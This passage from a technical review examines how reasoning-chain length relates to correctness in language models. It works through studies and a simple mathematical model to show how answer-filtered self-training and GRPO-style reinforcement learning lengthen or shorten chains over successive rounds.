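Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted reasoning models' chains for each MATH question into five groups by length. The advantage of shorter chains became evident at the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels.

MATH's levels describe how hard a problem is for people. Hassid and colleagues instead divided questions into thirds by each model's own success rate. In the hardest third of the competition problems, right chains were still 1,400 to 8,700 tokens shorter than wrong ones, depending on the model. In the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, right chains were 200 to 500 tokens longer than wrong ones for three models and the same length for the fourth.

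The format of the test could explain the difference. GPQA is multiple choice, so when a question is too hard for a model, some of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect shorter chains for lucky guesses than for unlucky ones. The competition problems have numerical answers, which are much harder to guess. These averages also pool all the questions in a third, so they still include some of the between-question effect.

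That effect is much larger in comparisons that pool different questions. For R1-Preview on MATH, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* reports an average of 2,460 tokens for right answers and 6,106 for wrong ones, largely because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more errors. *BARREL* (2025) finds the same pattern outside mathematics, on multiple-choice questions with one right answer and up to six wrong ones. Wrong answers were longer in all five models tested, and QwQ-32B used 136.5% more tokens for them. These figures don't show whether the longer or shorter of two chains for the same question is more likely to be right.

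Chains don't always get longer as questions get harder. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, average length was greatest on questions the model sometimes solved and lower on those it never solved. The paper calls this underthinking and suggests that the models may fail to recognise how hard these questions are.

### What happens when researchers change the length?

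Even among chains for the same question, length could predict failure without causing it, because attempts that start badly tend to run on.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested how early in a chain the model goes wrong. They cut wrong chains off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, had the model continue from each cut, and compared the accuracy of the continuations with the model's accuracy when it started from scratch. For most of the wrong chains, accuracy had already dropped substantially at the 20% cut, and it dropped further at later cuts. This was consistent with what they found when they read individual chains, where the long ones typically followed a wrong approach from early on or spent too long analysing the problem's assumptions.

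This is good evidence that much of the extra length is a symptom. It should be read with caution, because the researchers recorded the first cut at which accuracy fell past a threshold, and noisy estimates would make that point look earlier than it is. However, Wang and Reid found that length hardly predicts accuracy among chains with the same plan, which supports the same conclusion.

A longer chain can still correct a bad start if the model abandons the failed approach. Wang, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to drop a chain and solve the problem again from the beginning. The share of such restarts rose from 0.5% to more than 30%, and accuracy rose more than it did under standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

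Other experiments shorten the reasoning and show that a model can easily write too little. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Ayeong Lee, Ethan Che and Tianyi Peng used prompts that compress reasoning to different degrees. Each question had a sharp threshold in tokens. The model solved it with a longer chain and failed with a shorter one. Across prompts, accuracy depended mainly on the length of the reasoning and much less on how it was compressed.

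Such a threshold is compatible with short chains doing better in ordinary sampling. When a reasoning model isn't asked to be brief, even the shortest of 20 chains has thousands of tokens, which may be well above what the question needs. In LN-Super-49B, the shortest chains on competition problems averaged about 7,100 tokens. Prompts that ask for a few sentences test much shorter lengths.

Cutting a chain off partway is a harsher test. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues stopped reasoning models early and required an answer, accuracy fell drastically, and under the tightest limits it approached the level of general-purpose models. The loss depends on how hard the questions are. On grade-school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 can lose nearly half of its usual 1,400 tokens with little effect on accuracy. An interrupted chain also differs from one that is short but complete, because the interruption may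 come just before the decisive step.

Training a model to write less avoids that problem. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B write ten chains for each of 1,000 questions, then fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortest, the longest or a random chain for each question. The copy trained on the shortest chains scored 57.9% on the three competitions, against 56.3% for random chains and 56.0% for the longest, and used about 6% fewer tokens than the random-chain copy. These differences are small, and the comparison doesn't isolate length. Hassid and colleagues describe no check on the answers, and QwQ-32B's shorter chains are more often right, so the short training set probably contained fewer mistakes.

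Yi and colleagues produced much larger reductions with reinforcement learning. Their reward favours right answers and penalizes each output according to how much its length differs from that of the shortest right answer in its group. On competition mathematics, the outputs of their model with 7 billion weights became 62% shorter while accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The reward for right answers may have contributed to the gain, but the result shows that most of the model's earlier text was unnecessary. When they removed the reward for right answers and set the target to the length of the shortest output, right or wrong, training collapsed within 100 steps.

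These experiments suggest that length has a direct effect mainly when a chain is too short for the necessary work. Among longer chains, much of the link between length and failure comes from attempts that went wrong early. Extra steps can also make failure more likely by themselves, as in the addition experiments, but those models could not correct a mistake once they had made it.

An answer filter changes the average length whenever length correlates with correctness, whatever the cause of the correlation. With the gap of 5,541 tokens from *ShorterBetter*, the previous section's formula gives a drop in average length of about 2,770 tokens on a question with a 50% pass rate, and about 550 tokens at 90%. The shift would be close to zero for a general-purpose model with almost no gap. The filter would select for longer chains only where many of a model's attempts are too short for the question,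 which is most likely with a weak model that produces short chains and is working on problems near the limit of its ability.

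## When does a change in length compound over rounds?

A change in length compounds when training changes how the model writes in general, including on new questions. If the model only learns to reproduce the kept reasoning chains for the same questions, the length changes once and then stays the same.

### When the filter acts only once

In the earlier mix of 600-token and 200-token chains, the filter raises the average length from 280 tokens to 292. Suppose all these chains answer a single question, and training makes the model write only the kept chains, in the same proportions. Those chains all have the right answer, so the filter removes nothing in later rounds and the average stays at 292 tokens.

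In general, exact copying changes the probability of a chain c for a question q from π₀ to

π₁(c | q) = π₀(c | q) · A(c) / p(q)

where A(c) is one if the chain passes and zero if it fails, and p(q) is the pass rate. A second round changes nothing, because A(c) is now one for every chain the model writes.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, derive the same update for a model trained on unlimited samples. They point out that this update would guarantee success after one round whatever the starting model, which doesn't happen in practice. In one of their experiments, the first round raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score on held-out mathematics problems from 18.9% to 35.2%, and the score was only 36.1% after the third.

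Exact copying would also make flaws permanent. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step reasoning example in which the model can look back at the question before the second step, so it can get the first step wrong and still reach the right answer. Once the model has fit these flawed chains exactly, they stay in the training data in every later round. By the same logic, repeated filtering can't remove padding from a chain that reaches the right answer.

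### When a style carries over to new questions

Now suppose that every round uses new questions, so the model can't reuse old chains. What it learns from the kept set is how often to write in each style. Let x be the share of chains in a long style, a the pass rate of that style and b the pass rate of a short style. After filtering, the long style's share is xa / (xa + (1 − x)b), so its odds become

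x′ / (1 − x′) = (a / b) · x / (1 − x)

Each round multiplies the odds of the long style over the short one by the ratio of their pass rates. If the long style passes 60% of the time and the short one 50%, the odds grow by 20% per round. A long style that starts with a 20% share reaches about 38% after five rounds and 61% after ten. If long chains are 600 tokens and short ones 200, the average length rises from 280 tokens to about 353 after five rounds and 443 after ten.

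These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes the two styles have fixed lengths and pass rates, and that training exactly reproduces the mix of styles among the kept answers. Growth is fastest when the styles are about equally common, at roughly 18 tokens per round, and slows as the long style takes over.

If the pass rates are reversed, the same process shortens the chains. The long style's share falls to 9% after five rounds and 4% after ten, and the average chain length falls to about 237 and then 216 tokens.

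In this model, average length rises by 58% over the ten rounds of growth, while the pass rate rises only from 52% to 56%. A plateau in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that length has stopped changing.

Applying the same weight every round has a compounding effect on styles but not on individual chains. A chain's weight is one or zero, so applying it again has no further effect. A style's weight is its pass rate, so after t rounds the odds between two styles with pass rates a and b have changed by a factor of (a/b)ᵗ.

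Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found this kind of accumulation in a theoretical model where people choose their favourite from several generated images and the next model trains on the chosen ones. When people choose from a very large number of images, each round multiplies an image's probability by eʳ, where r measures how much people like it, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the factor is eᵗʳ.

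*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) describes a similar accumulation for language models trained on answers weighted by a graded reward. It also distinguishes extra rounds from extra passes over the same data. In the style model, more passes over the first set of kept answers would only bring the long style's share closer to 23%. Reaching 26% takes a second round of sampling and filtering.

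The same mathematics appears in evolutionary theory as the replicator equation. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) describes a version in which individuals copy a randomly chosen member of the population with a probability equal to that member's payoff. A behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. A writing style spreads the same way, with its pass rate as the payoff, except that the filter also divides the difference by the average pass rate.

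The style model gives every kept chain equal weight. Averaging the loss within each chain, as some published formulas do, would reverse the result. If training fitted that loss perfectly, the long style's odds would fall to 0.4 times their previous value each round, and its share would drop from 20% to about 0.3% in five rounds.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The main theory in *RL-STaR* assumes that the model writes each step from the previous one alone. Training then changes individual steps, which the model recombines into new chains, so the filter still has failures to remove in the next round. Changes to these reusable steps compound for much the same reason that changes in style do.

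In the simplest case, a chain has two steps with two options each. Chang and colleagues measure the model's skill at a step by δ, which is zero for random guessing and one for a step that is always right. After one round, both steps have

δ′ = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂)

If both start at 0.2, each step is right 60% of the time. The pass rate rises from 52% to 57%, then 72%, then 93% over three rounds. It rises much faster than in the style model because the odds that a step is right square each round instead of growing by a constant factor. A wrong step passes the filter only if the other step is wrong too, and that becomes rarer as the model improves.

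Chang and colleagues prove that the model converges to correct reasoning for any fixed number of steps if it starts out better than random guessing at every step, or at all but one. The share of flawed chains in the kept set then falls towards zero. They tested the theory by training GPT-2 and two other small models on short tasks, such as converting decimal numbers to binary. The results roughly matched the predictions, but the models improved faster than expected because they gave common steps a higher probability than the steps' frequency in the kept set.

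The theory does not cover changes in length, because every chain in it has the same number of steps. Chang and colleagues note that their analysis no longer applies when correct solutions differ in their number of steps.

The argument for ReST-EM is more general. Singh and colleagues treat the method as expectation-maximization, which alternates between weighting the model's outputs by reward and fitting the model to the weighted outputs. With exact optimization, this never reduces a lower bound on the log-probability of success. The bound doesn't include length either, so the guarantee holds whether chains grow, shrink or stay the same. In practice, Singh and colleagues saw diminishing gains after a couple of rounds and suspected overfitting to the small set of training problems.

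### Harder questions enter the kept set

The average length of the kept chains can also rise because the model starts to solve harder questions. In the earlier example, the easy question had 150-token chains and a 90% pass rate, and the hard one had 600-token chains and a 10% pass rate, so the kept chains averaged 195 tokens. If the hard question's pass rate rises to 30% and then 50%, the average rises to about 263 and then 311 tokens, although the chains for each question are as long as before. The growth ends at 375 tokens, when both questions have the same pass rate.

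This effect can appear even when the model copies the kept chains exactly. The first kept set averages 195 tokens. After training on it, the model answers both questions correctly every time, so the second kept set averages 375 tokens. Only the mix of chains for each question stays fixed after the first round.

Liu and colleagues' theory includes a feedback loop of this kind, in which a better model gets more of its answers accepted and so has more data for the next round. But the mix of questions may change slowly. Koh and colleagues ranked questions by how often they entered the training data. Three rounds later, 72.4% of the questions in the bottom quarter and 91.2% of those in the top quarter were still in the same quarter. When they deliberately sampled harder questions, flawed reasoning became more common among the correct answers.

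Developers can also make the questions harder on purpose. Liu and colleagues tried schedules that moved from easy to medium to hard problems over three rounds, and on many topics these gave better final accuracy than a fixed mix. If harder problems need longer chains, such a schedule would make the kept chains longer even if the model's style stayed the same.

### Growth because the task needs more steps

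In an experiment by Shin, Chen and colleagues (*Compositional Self-Improvement*, 2026), a model's outputs grew because it learned to complete longer tasks. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, translated instructions into Bash pipelines, sequences of text-processing commands where each command works on the output of the one before. For example, an instruction to take the first five lines and sort them in descending order needs two commands.

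The model first learned 119 single commands, then trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands in successive rounds. To create the training data, it wrote a command for each step separately, and a program joined them. A quarter of each training batch repeated the single commands. The only filter checked whether the pipeline was well formed, so this was not self-training filtered for correct answers. About 9% of the pipelines in the first round's training data were wrong, and 30% in the third.

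Before these rounds, the model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. After one round on two-command pipelines, it usually wrote the right number of commands, even for most longer pipelines. Over three rounds, accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands rose from 5% to 88%. The last two rounds helped most with five- and six-command pipelines, where the model also got better at combining commands it could already write separately.

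Most of the growth in output therefore happened in one round, and the output had a natural limit of one command per step. The growth didn't require longer outputs to pass more often in general, since an extra command would usually make a two-step pipeline wrong.

In a separate test on addition, Shin and colleagues discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest one for sums of the same size. The model learned to add nine-digit numbers but got no further in 16 rounds, because the filter let through wrong sums of the right length. When the training answers instead came from joining the sums of smaller blocks of digits, the model reached 23 digits in eight rounds.

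### What slows or stops compounding

A style can still spread when each round retrains the original model. If training reproduces the kept mix exactly, the starting weights make no difference, because the model learns the mix from the data. The starting weights matter when training is incomplete. Suppose each round moves the model only halfway from its starting mix to the kept mix. If each round continues from the latest weights, average length still reaches about 355 tokens after ten rounds. If each round restarts from the original model, average length levels off at about 294 tokens, because every round begins with the original 20% share.

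Adding the same seed data in every round has a similar effect. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing in data from a fixed source keeps the model within a bounded distance of that source, while the average reward still rises above its starting level. The effect on length depends on the seed data. Long human solutions would raise the average length of the training data, whereas examples with the original mix of styles would keep it near its starting value.

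Compounding also slows if the two pass rates converge. Once both styles solve nearly every question, the ratio a/b is close to one and filtering barely changes the mix of styles. The table gives calculated figures for how much each of these changes limits growth in the style model.

| Version of the style model | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
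| Fixed pass rates of 60% and 50% | 280 | 292 | 353 | 443 | 600 |
| A quarter of the training data has the original mix of styles | 280 | 289 | 312 | 324 | 329 |
| Training goes halfway to the kept mix, restarting from the original model | 280 | 286 | 293 | 294 | 294 |
| Both styles' failure rates fall by a fifth each round | 280 | 292 | 318 | 328 | 333 |

Even modest limits of this kind prevent most of the growth. The large increase in the first row requires a pass-rate advantage to persist for many rounds while nothing shifts the mix back.

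A token cap can remove that advantage. If the cap cuts off one in six of the long chains, whether or not they would have reached a right answer, the long style's pass rate falls from 60% to 50%. Its share then stops growing, and would shrink under a tighter cap.

Filtering also requires variety among the samples. Ferbach and colleagues show that the minimum gain in each round is proportional to how much the rewards vary, and that repeated selection eventually removes this variation. Filtering can't spread a style that the model never samples, including one that earlier rounds eliminated.

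Chance can also remove a style. With only 100 kept chains, random variation would typically move the long style's share by about four percentage points in a round, more than the three points the filter adds at the start.

Sampling at a low temperature can also eliminate uncommon styles. Chang and colleagues found that lower temperatures sped up convergence by concentrating probability on the most likely steps. Suppose the first token of a chain determines its style. A temperature of 0.5 would square the odds, so a long style with a 20% share would supply only 6% of the samples. The long style's share would fall below 1% in two rounds, despite its higher pass rate.

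With more than two styles, the process favours the one with the highest pass rate, which needn't be the longest. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding result for graded rewards, where repeated selection converges on the best outputs the original model could produce. If accuracy rises with length and then falls, average length should move towards the length at which accuracy peaks, from either side. For reasoning models that already write chains well past that length, compounding would make the chains shorter.

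## What happened to length in actual self-training runs?

In the few published runs that filter only on the final answer and measure length, models' output mostly became shorter or stayed about the same length. The clearest exception is a set of grade-school word problems, on which output grew by about 10%. Some projects deliberately increase length by selecting long chains. Hardly anyone has published chain length after each round, so there is little direct evidence on whether changes compound from round to round.

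### Shorter on three tasks, longer on one

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) ran STaR as a baseline for their own method, which adds a length penalty. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The training questions came in equal numbers from four datasets: ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and ProofWriter (logical deduction).

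After STaR, the smaller model's outputs on the test questions averaged 222.7 tokens, compared with 261.9 for the original model with five worked examples in its prompt. The larger model's average fell from 253.6 to 215.1. Both reductions are about 15%, and average accuracy rose for both models. The table gives the average output length in tokens for each dataset.

| Dataset | 3B, original with examples | 3B, after STaR | 8B, original with examples | 8B, after STaR |
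|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 169.6 | 121.0 | 147.9 | 119.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 182.0 | 130.0 | 153.6 | 143.6 |
| GSM8K | 236.9 | 259.7 | 232.7 | 256.9 |
| ProofWriter | 459.2 | 380.0 | 472.1 | 340.4 |

Output on GSM8K grew by about 10% in both models, which is more than the margins of error. This may be because GSM8K's answers are numbers, so a chain that skips a necessary calculation seldom passes the filter. On the other three datasets the model chooses from a few options, so a chain that is too short can still pass by luck. The models were also fairly weak and wrote short chains on GSM8K problems they often got wrong, and a filter should favour longer chains under those conditions. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test this explanation.

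Training shortened chains mainly on questions that the original model could answer without any reasoning. On those questions, the smaller model's chains fell from 170 tokens to 128 and the larger model's from 151 to about 130. On the harder questions, the smaller model's chains fell only from 210 to 195, and the larger model's went from 197.5 to 202, a difference within the margin of error.

Several things changed besides the filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The original model had five worked examples to imitate, while the trained model saw only the question. Pretrained models also tend to ramble. One sample from the original model, about why a puddle dries up, uses almost the same words to reject one option after another. Fine-tuning on finished chains could reduce this repetition and teach the model when to stop, even if some of those chains had wrong answers.

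The trained models were also right more often. On ProofWriter, the larger model's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 55.8% while its output became 28% shorter. If wrong answers were longer than right ones, as they usually are, part of that reduction came from having fewer wrong answers.

A better test of the filter would train one copy of the model on correct chains and another on the same number of unfiltered chains, then compare the lengths of the chains they produce. The study has no such control. It also reports length only at the end of training, which ran for five rounds. Each round restarted from the original model, which makes it harder for length growth to compound.

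### Three rounds on a counting task

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO using the same questions, answer check and token cap. The questions were program-generated number puzzles. In one, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median. The answer is 652.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base. Chaudhry trained it with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and repeated each main run with three random seeds. There were three sets of training questions:

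- The easy set had 100 questions that the original model solved in at least six of eight attempts.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard questions. A hard question was one that the model solved at most once in eight attempts.
- The curated set had the 73 questions from the mixed set that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

For the one-round runs, Chaudhry sampled 192 chains per question from the original model, kept every distinct correct chain and fine-tuned on them. The three-round run used the curated set, with 64 chains per question in each round. Rounds two and three sampled from the latest model and continued training from its weights. GRPO drew fresh samples at each of 300 steps.

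Chaudhry tested the models on 300 new puzzles of the same kind and on 200 harder ones with more steps and wider ranges of numbers. The table gives averages over the three seeds, except for the original model, which needed only one test.

| Training | Accuracy, test puzzles | Truncated, test puzzles | Truncated, harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| One round, easy set | 65.9% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
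| One round, mixed set | 69.6% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| One round, curated set | 66.9% | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Three rounds, curated set | 70.1% | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| GRPO, easy set | 74.3% | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| GRPO, mixed set | 78.8% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| GRPO, curated set | 77.8% | 7.6% | 34.8% |

Filtered fine-tuning reduced truncation on the test puzzles, and three rounds reduced it more than one round did. On the harder puzzles, it left truncation close to the original model's rate. GRPO roughly doubled truncation on the test puzzles when it trained on the mixed or curated set, and raised it much more on the harder ones. Even with the token cap doubled, GRPO's curated-set models hit the limit on 11% to 31% of the harder puzzles, depending on the seed. Both methods used the same answer check, so the check alone can't explain the difference.

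Chaudhry attributes the fall in truncation after filtered fine-tuning to the model learning to stop. A GRPO control run supports this explanation. It rewarded any finished output with an explicit final answer, right or wrong, and truncation on the test puzzles fell to 1.0%. Reducing truncation therefore does not require selecting for correct answers, although this control had only one seed.

The truncation rates are weak evidence about the length of ordinary chains. The cap was 4,352 tokens, while the original model's correct chains had a median length of 261 to 617 tokens, depending on the type of puzzle. A typical chain could have doubled without reaching the cap. In the earlier style model, three rounds raise the average from 280 tokens to about 321, which would leave truncation almost unchanged. The rates are also based on few truncated chains, 13 out of 300 puzzles for the original model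 (4.3%) and about five after three rounds (1.6%). The results rule out runaway growth over three rounds but not a modest increase.

Easy questions were heavily overrepresented in the kept set. Hard questions made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept chains, or 7.5%. This probably made the training chains shorter. Puzzles with more steps are likely to be harder on average, and among puzzles with small ranges of numbers, the median correct chain rose from 261 tokens for two-step puzzles to 552 for five-step ones.

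Leaving the end-of-output token out of fine-tuning affected truncation more than the filter did. An early version of the training code made this mistake, and truncation on the validation puzzles rose to 36%. Chaudhry restarted all these runs with the token included. Had the mistake gone unnoticed, the result could easily have looked like evidence that self-training makes outputs longer.

Chaudhry tested only one model on one artificial task, with at most 100 training questions. The three-round run also refreshed its samples only three times, while in other studies the filtered methods that come closest to GRPO resample throughout training.

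### Projects that select for long chains

*Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes STILL-2, an early attempt to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The team first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning chains from two existing models, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-preview. The fine-tuned model then attempted hard problems up to 20 times each, and the team added its correct chains to the training data. Each new round of fine-tuning restarted from the original Qwen model.

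Besides filtering by answer, Min and colleagues removed relatively short chains from the initial data, because longer ones seemed to give better results, and did so again at each later step. They also favoured chains with high perplexity, meaning that the current model gave them a low probability. They concentrated on hard problems because easy ones often added little and could lower accuracy.

They compared three mixtures of training data. The lengths in the table are averages for the training chains, presumably in tokens, not for the trained models' output. MATH-OAI is a set of 500 competition problems.

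| Training mixture | Average length | MATH-OAI | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard mathematics problems | 2,866 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 56.8% |
| Mathematics only | 3,389 | 87.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% | 62.4% |
| All sources | 3,162 | 89.8% | 40.0% | 56.1% | 62.0% |

Leaving the hard problems out of the full mixture made the data 9% shorter and lowered the average score by 5.2 points. Min and colleagues conclude that hard problems help because their longer solutions teach the model to reason at length. However, the comparison changes difficulty and length together, so the hard problems might have helped for other reasons. The difference on AIME is only two problems out of 30.

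Training on the model's own chains improved its accuracy. Trained on 1,100 chains from the other reasoning models, it scored 86.0% on MATH-OAI and 48.0% on GPQA. Adding 1,800 of its own chains raised these scores to 89.8% and 56.1%, about the same as training on 3,900 chains from the other models. Min and colleagues pooled correct chains from several experiments and drew the training data from the pool, so these results don't show the effect of each successive round. They found the gains from repeated training came mostly in the first few rounds, and they expected to run out of hard problems with known answers soon afterward.

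In a later project, *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) also used length to choose training data. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build datasets for reasoning models, changing one part of the process at a time and usually fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Their chains came from a stronger teacher model, so this was not self-training, but the same questions arose about which chains to keep.

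Selecting questions by a language model's rating of their difficulty, or by the length of a model's responses, worked better than standard methods for filtering pretraining text. None of the answer-filtering methods tested produced a significant improvement. Selecting questions with long responses deliberately uses the between-question effect, so its success is not evidence that wordier solutions make better training data.

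### Many studies report accuracy by round, but not length

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of reasoning chains for the same question, one right and one wrong. The method closely resembles answer-filtered self-training, but it also learns from failures. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Pang and colleagues don't report the chain lengths after each round.

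Several training choices would have affected length, in different directions. The part of the loss that imitates correct chains divides by length, which favours short ones. The training data also excluded examples too long for the model's context window. But a question needs at least one wrong attempt to form a pair, so easy questions dropped out as the model improved. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The remaining questions may have needed longer chains.

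The experiments also suggest why filtered fine-tuning might change length less than the calculations in earlier sections predict. Fine-tuning on correct chains alone also raised the probability of wrong chains, which ended up close to that of the correct ones. If wrong chains become more probable, their lengths continue to influence what the model writes.

In the more recent *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) also report accuracy for successive rounds but not length. They trained models for up to three rounds on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. In most runs the model judged its own answers, and in some a program checked them against the known solution.

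None of the five studies of repeated training in this section reports average chain length after every round. Doing so would take almost no extra work, because each round already begins by sampling many chains.

### Which choices set the direction?

A model's initial chain length is one of the strongest influences on how length changes during training. Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers plot length more often. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) tracks three models that already wrote long chains with a lot of checking and backtracking, and their outputs became shorter on most tests. Outputs from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which did less checking, shrank and then grew.

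Seed data can change this starting point before self-training begins. STILL-2's initial training turned a general-purpose model into one that wrote long chains. Such models tend to be right more often when their chains are shorter, so filtering only for correct answers would probably have reduced length in later rounds. The rule against short chains pushed toward longer chains.

An explicit length rule is the most direct way to make a model's responses longer or shorter. *SEER* (2025), for example, describes a method that discards chains much longer than the median. Selection rules that don't mention length can also have a large effect on it. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines methods that select responses to which a model assigns a high average probability per token. The selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for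 the rest.

Average probability rose as responses got longer, so total length did not cause the gap. The paper attributes it to differences in the length of individual reasoning steps. STILL-2 instead preferred chains with low probability, which may have made its training data even longer if the same pattern held there.

The mix of questions also affects length, but its effect on the samples can differ from its effect on the kept set. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a reinforcement learning strategy that drops questions once the model has fully solved them. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became much longer, often approaching the length limit, because many of the remaining questions were too hard for it. In answer-filtered self-training, failed attempts like these would raise the average length of all outputs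 but would be excluded from the kept set.

Limiting the number of chains per question can give hard questions more weight. Chaudhry found at least one correct chain for 95 of the 100 questions in the mixed set. If the other five were all hard, keeping at most ten chains per question could have raised the hard questions' share from 7.5% to as much as 31%. STILL-2 went further by leaving out most easy problems and sampling each hard one until it got a correct chain or ran out of attempts.

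The token cap matters most when chains are already long. Chaudhry set it 25% above the 99th percentile of correct chain lengths for the puzzle type with the longest tail, so at first it removed almost no correct chains. Even a cap of 2,048 tokens would have cut off no more than 4.2% of the original model's correct chains for any puzzle type. If chains grew from round to round, a fixed cap would reject more correct ones.

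## Why does length grow in reinforcement learning, and is the cause the same?

Reinforcement learning has lengthened outputs much more than the filtered runs in the previous section did. The cause is partly the same, because both methods favour outputs of whichever length is more often correct. But reinforcement learning also penalizes wrong outputs, and in the most direct comparison of the two methods, outputs grew longer only when training included that penalty.

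### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-AI trained it from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning and skipping the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and simple rules rewarded right answers and the correct format. The reward did not depend on length, but the average output on the training questions grew throughout the run, eventually to thousands of tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

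According to DeepSeek-AI, responses grew longer because the model learned to think for longer, not because of any outside change. During training, the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative solutions, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

At least one outside change contributed to the growth in length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the company doubled the token cap from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. A higher cap raises the average length even without further training, and it lets more long chains earn a reward. The reported average combines right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't show which grew longer.

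### How GRPO weights long and short outputs

DeepSeek-AI used GRPO. Within the group of outputs for one question, output i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the output, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and k of the N outputs are right. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage is then √((N − k)/k) for each right output and −√(k/(N − k)) for each wrong one. With two right outputs among eight, these are about +1.73 and −0.58.

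The original GRPO objective divides each output's contribution by its length. Two terms that limit how far the model can move are left out here:

J = E[ (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ Aᵢ · ρᵢₜ ]

G is the number of outputs in the group, and Tᵢ is the length of output i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of output i's t-th token under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Dividing by Tᵢ spreads an output's advantage across its tokens, as the table shows for the group with two correct outputs.

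| Output | Advantage | Per token, if 200 tokens long | Per token, if 2,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0087 | +0.00087 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0029 | −0.00029 |

GRPO's formula averages the loss within each response, so a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets ten times the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 2,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this as a length bias that favours short outputs among the right ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. Answer-filtered self-training that averages the loss within each chain has only the bias towards short outputs, because it never trains on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also concludes that, with GRPO's formula, training on right outputs alone favours shorter responses and training on wrong outputs alone favours longer ones.

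The two halves have opposite effects on length, and a short calculation shows which is stronger. Suppose the model can either finish at 200 tokens or run on to 2,000, and its chance of being right is q in both cases. If the question's overall pass rate is p, the expected advantage of either choice is (q − p) / √(p(1 − p)). Without the division by length, the two choices have equal weight and training favours neither. With the division, the short option counts ten times as much, so training favours stopping if q is above p and running on if q is below p.

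The bias therefore shortens chains that are likely to end in a correct answer and lengthens chains that are likely to end in a wrong one. The two effects would cancel if the model's chance of answering correctly were the same at every such point.

Fatemi and colleagues dispute this account. They argue that a longer output has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up, so its total weight in the loss is no smaller. That is true of the whole output, but the choice between stopping and continuing happens at a single token, and the weight on that token does shrink. Fatemi and colleagues still expect wrong outputs to grow, but for a different reason: penalizing a wrong output lowers the probability of its end token, so the model becomes more likely to continue past that point.

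How much the division contributed to R1-Zero's growth is uncertain, because the GRPO formula in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* omits it.

### What remains when the division is gone

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the bias. Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum output length, instead of each output's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on MATH questions with each version.

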